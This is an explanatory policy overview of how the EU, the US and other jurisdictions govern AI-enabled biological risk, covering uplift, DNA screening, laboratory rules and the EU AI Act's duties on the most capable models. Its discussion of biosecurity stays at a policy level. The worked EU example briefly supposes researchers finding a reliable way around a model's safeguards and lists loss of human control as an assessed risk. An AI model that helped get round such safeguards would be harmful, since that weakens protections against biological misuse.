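# How countries govern biological risk from AI: duties on models, light-touch policy and sector rules

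## How AI bears on biological risk, and where rules can act

Biological risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI models will make it easier to cause harm with pathogens or toxins. Policy debate focuses more on deliberate misuse, the subject of biosecurity, than on accidents in legitimate research, the subject of biosafety. Some governments place duties on the companies that develop AI models. Others leave the models largely to voluntary commitments and rely on rules for DNA suppliers, laboratories and research funding. A few combine the two approaches.

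People have misused biology without help from AI. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill, and in 2001 letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, observed that such incidents have mostly involved natural agents or slightly modified ones. The fear is that AI could enable more people to mount an attack or make the worst attack worse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, that improving models are lowering the expertise that misuse requires. Wheeler found that specialists in past weapons programmes, biotechnology, security and AI were much more divided.

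### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that can do many kinds of task, including biological ones. ChatGPT runs on such models, and its users ask questions and get answers in ordinary language. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Another is ESM3, which can also propose new proteins.

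Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew an early distinction between the risks from language models and those from biological design tools. He argued that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while biological design tools could increase the worst harm a skilled group is able to cause. If both spread without safeguards, more people would be able to cause that greater harm. At the time, he called most of these risks speculative.

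Sandbrink's case for the first worry rests on know-how. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed to produce biological weapons although a PhD virologist led the work. Gaps in understanding and laboratory skill were among the reasons, and Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might have filled some of them. A chatbot cannot pass on muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. But much laboratory craft consists of unwritten adjustments that people can put into words, or of knowledge scattered across several specialisms, and a language model can help with both.

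Language models have since become much better at this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and one OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cautions that doing well on this kind of troubleshooting test is not the same as making an experiment work.

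For the second worry, the fullest assessment is the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It found that biological tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though misuse would probably have only local consequences. It also found that the tools were much less able to predict how changes to a pathogen would affect its virulence, and that none could design a virus from scratch. That last finding is now partly out of date, because researchers have since used biological models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has yet shown the same for a new human pathogen.

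The line between the two kinds of model is also blurring. General-purpose models can now operate specialised biological tools for users, so a person who could not run a tool directly can ask for its output in plain words. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on it.

### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available means, such as internet search. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook, even if its answer looks alarming.

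To measure uplift, researchers give one group access to a model and another access to the internet only, set both the same task and compare the results. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, because such a study might break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and its results might be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer from these how much a model would help someone make a real weapon. The inference is uncertain, much of the information on state programmes is classified, and results so far are mixed.

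Uplift also depends as much on the user as on the model. Chan and colleagues expect a lone individual to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and to remain limited by physical skill. An organised group can do more with the same advice by pooling skills and equipment. A state programme may gain little relative to what it already has, but a modest gain could matter more there because of its staff and laboratories. Insiders pose a separate problem because they can get round the checks that stop outsiders. A single uplift figure for a model doesn't capture these differences, which is a problem for any law that needs a threshold.

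Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool designed to make molecules less toxic, and it then did the opposite. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) argues that blocking content reduces the usefulness of a biological model more than that of a chatbot. A chatbot can refuse some topics, such as the details of past bioweapons attacks, and remain almost as useful, but a biological model is dangerous because of the same ability that makes it useful, which is to understand and redesign living systems. It is also hard to define what to block, since the risk of a biological output depends on context and often on untested predictions.

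### From intention to release

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps: forming the intention to attack, choosing an agent, designing it, building it, testing it, preparing it as a weapon and releasing it. In practice the order is looser, because biological engineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results.

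Batalis divides the path to biological harm into a planning phase, done on paper or a computer, and a physical phase, which requires materials, equipment and hands-on work. AI helps mostly with planning. The National Academies committee concluded that biological AI tools help most with forming ideas and designing, help somewhat with learning from data, and do not necessarily make production easier.

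A digital design for a pathogen cannot infect anyone by itself, unlike a false news story, which can do damage as soon as a model has written it. Before the design can cause an infection, someone has to turn the file into physical material, find out whether it works (many AI designs do not) and bring it into contact with people.

Simple arithmetic shows what follows for policy. If an attack needs every step to succeed, and the steps are independent, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

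P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In an invented case, a person has a 1 in 2 chance of producing a usable design and a 1 in 100 chance of building it, so the overall chance is 1 in 200. An AI model that made the design step certain would raise the overall chance to 1 in 100. A rule that then cut the chance of building to 1 in 1,000 would lower the overall chance to 1 in 1,000, one-fifth of what it was originally. The basic appeal of rules on DNA and laboratories is that they can reduce risk in this way without changing the model.

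The argument can go wrong because it assumes that its terms are independent. A model that helps with design may also help with building, which would raise several terms together. Qureshi and colleagues stress this point against the view that a tool matters only if it changes the outcome by itself. The risk also depends on the number of attempts, and Sandbrink warned that people who believe the task has become easier may be more willing to try. Automated laboratories, which carry out experiments on a computer's instructions, could also lower the physical barrier.

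### The control points

A control point is a step between intention and harm where a rule can act. Five recur in the policy literature. They are listed here in the order a project would usually meet them.

| Control point | Who could be regulated | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keepers of biological databases; model developers | Limits on access to hazardous data, or its exclusion from training |
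| Model release and access | Model developers; cloud and computing providers | Tests before release, checks on users, monitoring, limits on publishing a model |
| DNA synthesis | Synthesis companies; makers of benchtop synthesizers; customers | Checks on orders and buyers before anything is made |
| Laboratory work | Laboratories; operators of automated facilities; research funders | Risk review, containment, human approval of sensitive steps |
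| Detection and response | Public-health agencies; intelligence and police services | Disease surveillance, investigation, stocks of medicines and vaccines |

Rules can act first on training data, because a biological model cannot learn what no dataset contains. The National Academies committee treated new datasets as the best early warning of new abilities, and recommended that US agencies watch for specific datasets and reassess the risk when they appear. Data control is a weak barrier on its own, though, because users of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) can train it further on material the developer left out.

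Open weights pose a larger problem at the next point, release and access. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can filter answers, check who is asking and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, it can do none of these things, and a rule introduced later can have little effect. Most biological AI tools are open-weight. Many come from university groups that believe in open science and often lack the money to run a controlled service, so a duty to restrict access would fall on groups quite unlike the large AI companies.

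DNA synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. Suppliers can screen both the order and the customer, whether or not AI helped design the sequence. Regulating at this step also determines who must comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the US screening policy of November 2026 places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. Supplier screening misses DNA that users make on benchtop synthesizers in their own laboratories, and some ways of obtaining a pathogen involve no synthetic DNA.

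Laboratory rules govern the experiment itself. Funders are often in a practical position to apply them, because scientists must describe their plans in a grant application before they begin, and a funder can attach safety conditions to the money. Conditions on public grants do not cover work that is privately funded or has little or no funding. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program is the exception, covering listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays. Checks could also take place at companies that run experiments for remote customers. When Batalis surveyed these companies in 2024, they faced no binding biosecurity requirements, though leading firms had adopted their own.

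Detection and response are the last safeguards if all earlier measures fail. Police or intelligence services may stop a plot before an agent is released. After a release, surveillance and medical countermeasures limit the spread, but they cannot prevent the first infections. They also limit the spread of natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. The ability to trace an agent to its source may also deter some attackers.

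### What the law already forbids

Nearly all countries share a legal baseline. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to prohibit non-state actors, especially terrorist groups, from making or acquiring such weapons. It also requires states to control related materials. National criminal law applies the prohibition to individuals.

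The Convention's enforcement is weaker than its prohibition because it has no verification protocol, an agreed system for checking that members comply. A working group of member states has been negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its conclusions by consensus. CBW Events (2026), which follows the talks, counted only five working days left before the mandate expires, with a session due in December 2026 and a review conference in 2027.

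Even perfect enforcement of the weapons ban would not cover most of the control points. The baseline prohibits biological weapons, and neither the Convention nor the resolution mentions AI models. The Convention also requires its members to avoid hampering peaceful economic and technological development, which is the purpose of nearly all biological research and biological AI. A university that publishes a protein model, or a company that ships a DNA order without checking it, does not violate the ban by that act alone, so any duties on them must come from other law.

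## Mitigation-focused, light-touch and sector-specific regulation told apart

The labels "mitigation-focused", "light-touch" and "sector-specific" describe different features of a rule, so a country does not have to choose just one. The features are what the rule applies to (an AI model or an activity such as selling DNA) and what it requires (nothing, disclosure or a reduction of risk).

### Two questions about any rule

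The answers give six possible positions. Each cell below holds a typical example.

| What the rule compels | Attached to an AI model | Attached to a biological activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A developer's voluntary promise to test for weapons risks | Voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders |
| Disclosure | A duty to publish a safety plan and report incidents | A duty to tell a public funder about risky experiments |
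| Reduction of risk | A duty to assess severe risks and reduce them | A duty to screen DNA orders, or a ban on funding certain experiments |

A mitigation-focused framework applies to models and compels developers to reduce severe risks, so it belongs in the bottom row of the models column. "Light-touch" describes how little a policy compels. People mostly use the term for policy on models, but it can also describe policy on DNA suppliers. "Sector-specific" describes only what a rule applies to, so it covers the whole right-hand column, from guidance to outright bans. A country can therefore have light-touch policy on models and strict rules for DNA suppliers.

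In general AI policy, "sector-specific" sometimes means that regulators of medicine, finance and other fields each supervise the use of AI in their own field. Such rules apply only when someone uses AI, whereas DNA screening applies whether or not AI is involved.

In the United States, the sector rule on DNA screening has become stricter while still covering the same activity. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, made the case for "soft" governance through voluntary guidelines, arguing that formal regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change as the technology moves. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, federal guidance followed in 2010 and set out what suppliers ought to do, and a 2024 framework required federally funded buyers to use only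 suppliers that kept to screening standards. The November 2026 policy then added verification and penalties, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

### Where seven jurisdictions stand

The next table applies the same two questions to the main jurisdictions. Each line gives the dominant rule and leaves out exceptions.

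| Jurisdiction | AI models | Biological activities |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Reduction of risk: the AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding safety rules for laboratories; the European Commission proposed DNA screening duties in December 2025 |
| US federal government | Mostly nothing: voluntary commitments and testing | Reduction of risk, mainly as a condition of federal funding |
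| US states | Disclosure, in California and, from January 2027, New York | Mostly federal rules |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to the most capable models: voluntary testing | Binding rules on dangerous pathogens; voluntary guidance on DNA screening |
| China | Binding duties on public AI services, aimed mainly at content | Reduction of risk under the Biosecurity Law |
| South Korea | Reduction of risk for the largest models under the AI Basic Act | Binding controls on high-risk pathogens |
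| Japan | Almost nothing: the AI law of 2025 has no penalties for developers | Binding controls on listed pathogens |

The right-hand column varies less than the middle one. The EU and all five national governments have binding rules for work with dangerous pathogens, so "light-touch" does not describe any of their biosecurity policies as a whole. They differ on whether model developers and DNA suppliers should also face binding rules.

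The line for the US federal government is the most likely to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, though it is unclear what they will do about AI. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for developers of very large models.

Some analysts see duties on models and sector rules as complements and want the United States to adopt both. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that safeguards on the most advanced models are mostly voluntary and that DNA screening requirements do not cover the whole private market. It recommends that licensed auditors enforce safeguards on models and that the law require screening of private as well as publicly funded orders.

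### Lu and Lewis on the American combination

Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (*Trends in Biotechnology*), offer an explanation of how the United States came to treat models and biology so differently. They describe a shift in US policy away from frameworks built on the "responsible development and use" of AI and towards American dominance of the industry, which suggests light regulation. But they also think US policymakers might be unusually willing to act on biosecurity, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2025 the White House attributed the COVID-19 pandemic to a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and in June of that year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended support for research that gives pathogens new capabilities.

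Later events fit their expectation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Yet in the same year the administration issued strict new policies on pathogen research and DNA orders.

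Concern about laboratory leaks is a good argument for containment rules and limits on funding, but a much weaker one for duties on AI developers, because a leak can happen in a laboratory that has never used an AI model. Officials can make policy based on what they believe about leaks without settling where COVID-19 came from, which members of Congress still dispute.

AI executives have backed the same combination, at least in part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such a rule puts the main costs on the DNA synthesis industry rather than on AI companies. Large US synthesis companies have still endorsed legislation for the whole US market, according to NTI, partly because responsible firms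 now compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

In their article, Lu and Lewis mainly object to framing the problem as one of dual use. They argue that this framing leads policymakers to weigh total risks against total benefits, then look for ways to prevent the worst harms while giving up as little of the benefits as possible. Under that approach, policymakers protect the benefits from regulation, but no one is responsible for producing them. Markets may not produce them either. For example, new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases can attract too little private investment even when they are valuable to patients.

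They therefore want governments to pay for such work directly and to support projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. One proposal they cite would have the US Department of the Interior fund sequencing of non-human life on public lands, which would supply data for training models. They also want public training programmes that teach both biology and computer science.

A government can reduce risks and fund benefits at the same time, and Lu and Lewis ask for both. One of their proposals would serve both aims. Public bodies could develop standard tests for dangerous capabilities in biological models, so that each developer doesn't have to invent its own, and governments could then require developers to use them. The objection therefore reveals a gap in the classification rather than supporting a light-touch approach. A research grant with no safety conditions compels nobody to do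 anything, so it appears in neither table, even if it does a lot of good.

The two aims sometimes conflict. A public budget for antibiotics need not interfere with a screening rule, but an ability removed from a biological model to reduce risk is often, as Batalis argued, one that makes the model useful. Lu and Lewis accept that governments may face hard choices as the risks and benefits become clearer, and they suggest involving the public widely in those choices.

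### Three hard cases

**A voluntary code backed by a binding law.** The EU's approach to general-purpose AI is mitigation-focused, even though its Code of Practice is voluntary. Signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it meets the AI Act, and a developer that refuses to sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. Codes like this should be classified by the legal duties a company would still have if it did not take part. Under EU law, a developer of one of the most capable models would still have to reduce risk. In the United Kingdom, a developer that withdrew from voluntary testing would break no law specific to such models.

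Utah's HB 286, which did not pass, is a clear example of a bill that requires only disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have given employees who reported problems a right to sue.

Such a law is binding, so it does more than a voluntary commitment. It may also reduce risk indirectly, because companies dislike publishing a plan that looks careless. But if a company can comply by honestly publishing a weak plan, the law requires disclosure but not any particular level of safety. California's SB 53, a similar law that is in force, goes slightly further by requiring the largest developers to follow the plans they publish. These developers still choose most of what their plans promise, so the law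 remains closer to a disclosure rule than a mitigation rule.

A disclosure law looks light-touch next to the EU's AI Act, but some opponents think even disclosure is too much. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. People who want stricter rules, in turn, object when mitigation duties are reduced to disclosure. When Colorado replaced a broad 2024 AI law with one based on public notices, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's law did not concern biology, but the complaint shows why disclosure needs its own row.

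**The United States government opposes AI regulation but sets a strict condition on research grants.** In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. If a project might lead to such research, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Funded researchers whose work may have met the definition must stop at once and notify the authorities within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

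The policy compels those it binds to reduce risk. Its duties apply only to laboratories that choose to accept the award, so the objection that it is not regulation has some legal force. But a university that depends on federal grants can hardly refuse them. The policy also makes compliance material to federal payment decisions under the law on false claims, so a university that gives a false assurance could face consequences beyond the loss of a grant.

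The administration's policy restricts physical experiments and largely leaves AI unregulated, including models that may have suggested those experiments. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The funding rules apply once a researcher proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the idea came from a computer. A White House group will monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov notes that the policy does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI.

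### Coverage and strictness

Neither question addresses a rule's coverage, meaning the actors, models and transactions it actually binds. Coverage is different from strictness, which is how much the rule demands of those it covers. A very strict rule can have little effect if most of the risk comes from actors, models or transactions it doesn't cover.

As a rough guide, suppose that a rule binds a share c of the risky activity and removes a share r of the risk there. If nobody changes their behaviour to avoid the rule, the total reduction is:

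R = c × r

In a hypothetical example, a strict rule removes 90% of the risk from the activity it covers, but it covers only 30% of all activity, so it removes 27% of the total risk. A milder rule that covers all activity and removes 40% of the risk is more effective. People also try to avoid rules, and someone planning harm has more reason than most to look for a supplier or laboratory outside them. Where that is possible, this calculation overstates what a narrow rule achieves.

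The July research policy shows that coverage and strictness can vary within one document. The funding ban applies to federally funded projects. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must also assess its other biological research and report dangerous gain-of-function work funded by other sources. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, though failure to do so may count against them if they seek federal money later. The policy acknowledges that ending all such research would take further legislation.

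The screening policy of November 2026 has the same weakness, because it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would widen the coverage. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, without tying that duty to research grants.

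Screening can spread beyond what the law requires. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to sell to the US market, which could spread the practice without a treaty. However, a supplier that serves only private customers has little commercial incentive to screen.

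Separate targets for coverage and performance are useful. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to firms that screen, just meeting both targets would mean that 72% of all firms screened well. The other 28% would matter a great deal if a malicious buyer could identify them, so Monrad and colleagues add a further target that policies and public disclosures should not make weak suppliers easy to find.

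Laws on AI models also cover only some developers, and legislators often set the cutoff by the amount of computation used in training. Both Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Utah's bill would have reserved its heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. Such limits spare small companies and universities the cost of compliance, but they also leave out any smaller developer whose model is dangerous because of its biological training data rather than its size.

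## European Union duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act also uses training computation to pick out the developers with the heaviest duties. Its cutoff of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act. Unlike those two measures, the AI Act lets developers contest their classification and lets the European Commission add models below the cutoff. The duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

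### How a model comes under the duties

The EU AI Act's duties on the most capable models apply only to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language. This test appears to leave out most biological AI models. The Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but none of these duties directly addresses biological risk.

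The duties on severe risk apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, for instance through foreseeable harm to public health, and be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model.

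The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes into this class. A model qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In principle, the duties could cover a general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology even if its training took less computation than the threshold.

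A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. If it does not, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Providers can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they must base this argument on what the model can do.

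The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is under review. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years (statement reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

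Raising the threshold could weaken biosecurity, because a model that was among the best in 2025 can still help a novice in 2027, even if newer models are much better. The Act's definition of systemic risk creates the same problem, since it refers to the most advanced capabilities at any given time. The argument for accepting this is that safeguards on one model achieve little once many others offer the same help.

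### The four duties in Article 55

A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, the duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development, release and use.

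These duties also apply to models published under an open licence. Open-source providers can be exempt from some documentation duties only if their models do not pose systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Article 55 does not set a numerical limit on risk or require any particular test for biology. Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

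### What providers do under the Code

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. Zacherl, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, maintains an unofficial copy of the Code.

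A provider that signs this chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the policies that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. The framework explains how the provider will assess risks and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. For each model, the provider identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

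Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must therefore assess biological risk even if they consider it remote. The CBRN category includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do, which correspond to the two worries Sandbrink described. It covers help at every stage from designing a weapon to using it, while the proposed European Biotech Act would regulate DNA orders themselves.

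Providers must next model the risk by writing scenarios of how the AI model could lead to harm. They also gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a label such as "moderate", so two providers' estimates may be hard to compare.

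The evaluations must show what the model could do for someone trying to misuse it. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the malicious users in the scenarios. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Suitable methods include question sets, practical tasks, uplift studies and substitutes for classified material. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers must also check whether the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

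The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN risks, it must define its own measurable tiers based on what a model can do and justify them in its Framework. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, and may need to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model in the meantime.

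Providers largely choose their own safeguards. They can filter the training data, monitor questions and answers, train the model to refuse some requests, limit access to vetted users or keep the weights private at first. The safeguards must be robust against attack and suit the way the provider plans to release the model, which makes open-weight release harder to justify.

Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, so the Code also requires security measures. Providers must plan for insiders and for outside groups of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also plan for any other attackers they expect, which could include states. The requirement does not apply to a model less capable than an existing open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better one.

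Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The provider does not need external testing if the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. It is also exempt if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty.

Finally, the provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators.

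The report is due by the day of release, but a provider acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not receive the full evidence until three weeks after the public starts using the model. Providers can also redact material if national security laws require it, which could remove some of the most important findings on CBRN weapons.

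### Who signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. These non-signatories have all published open-weight models, for which lasting safeguards are hardest to build.

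A company that refuses to sign the Code must report its safety measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain why they are adequate, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It can do this with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to prove compliance in the same way as a company that never signed.

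### A model that might help novices

Suppose a company has signed the Code and trains a new language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model does as well as specialists on questions about laboratory problems. In a small uplift study with harmless tasks, novices do somewhat better with the model than with the internet alone, but the true effect could plausibly be zero or substantial. The company cannot rule out that the model would help novices cause biological harm.

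The table shows what the company must do and when.

| Stage | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Approve its Framework, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Before release | Assess CBRN and other systemic risks, arrange external tests, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
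| By the day of release | Send the Model Report, or an interim version if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
| After release | Monitor use, give external evaluators access and usually update the report every six months while the model is among its most capable |
| After a serious incident | Report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health |

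The hardest step is deciding whether to release the model. The Code has no explicit rule for a test result that fails to rule out danger, but the safety margin must allow for uncertainty in the tests, and the Code endorses precaution where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. A company that treated an unclear result as evidence of safety would struggle to write the detailed justification that the Model Report requires. It would be safer to assume that the model has reached the tier at which it can significantly help novices, and to apply the safeguards planned for that tier.

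The company would then test the model again with the safeguards in place, and external evaluators would do their own tests. If the company concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, it could release the model without waiting for the Commission's approval. But to publish the weights, it would have to show that the risk would stay acceptable after users had altered the model, which would be very difficult with the evidence in this example.

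Suppose researchers find a reliable way around the safeguards two months after release. Nobody has been hurt, so the deadlines for reporting deaths and injuries do not apply. The company must still reconsider its assessment, because one of its reasons for releasing the model no longer holds. It must also update the Model Report and, if the risk has become unacceptable, restrict or withdraw the model.

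The deadlines for reporting deaths and injuries may also work less well for biological harms than for others. They start when a provider learns that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it. After an unusual outbreak, investigators might need months to identify a person responsible, and longer to find out whether that person used an AI model.

The company is therefore the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can later disagree and order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

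### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

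Under Article 101, the maximum fine depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. Providers can be fined for breaking the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, or for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can therefore punish a provider for obstruction without first proving that its model is dangerous.

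The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

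It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about severe risks. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, sent replies about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to training content and copyright. The Commission has not publicly named the companies.

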